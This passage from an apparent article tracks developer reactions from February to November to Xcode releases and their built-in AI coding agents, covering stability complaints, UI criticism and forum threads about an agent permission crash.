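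Other developers share the complaint about stability. In March, Marco Arment asked whether someone at Apple could "vibe-code their way" to fixing a window that stopped him from working in Xcode until it had finished. David Deller found the tabs in 26.3 "slightly less bad" than in earlier 26 releases, but still worse than in Xcode 16. Krikorian and Weidlich's respondents commonly complained that Xcode and the simulator were slow.

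None of this shows that work on AI caused the other problems. Apple clearly has people working on AI in Xcode, since one manager said that he runs one of "a few different Xcode intelligence teams", but it isn't known whether they would otherwise be fixing tabs.

### From February to November

Steve Troughton-Smith went from keeping Codex away from his existing apps to having it look for bugs in one of them within about a month.

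Others were less impressed after the first excitement. In the spring, a forum user complained in *Is Xcode Intelligence Ready for Production?* that the feature answered more slowly than Gemini did on its own and often replied that it couldn't see a file in the project. It is unclear whether the user had chosen an agent or a chat model.

After Apple announced Xcode 27 in June, developers had new praise for the agents but also more criticism of Xcode itself. Alex Rosenberg called one of its windows "slop UI" for its odd spacing and un-Mac-like controls. Joachim Kurz mocked Apple for removing project templates that it had neglected for a decade. Jha, who had objected to Apple's priorities in February, reported that the Swift compiler crashed on his small apps.

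None of the posts that Tsai collected after the September release mentioned an agent. Jesse Squires hated that a dark editor theme now turned the whole program dark. Steven Woolgar complained about a broken keyboard shortcut, and Christian Beer about build errors and faulty code stubs. Peter Witham was pleased that he might have to configure Xcode's settings only once. Agents may have stopped being news, but a handful of posts is weak evidence for that.

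On Apple's forum, people were still discussing agents, mostly because their agents had stopped working. By November, the thread about the permission crash in Xcode 27 had about 1,900 views, and the request to "deslopify" Xcode had 173. The crash thread had been open longer, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the people posting in it were annoyed because they wanted to use the agent.
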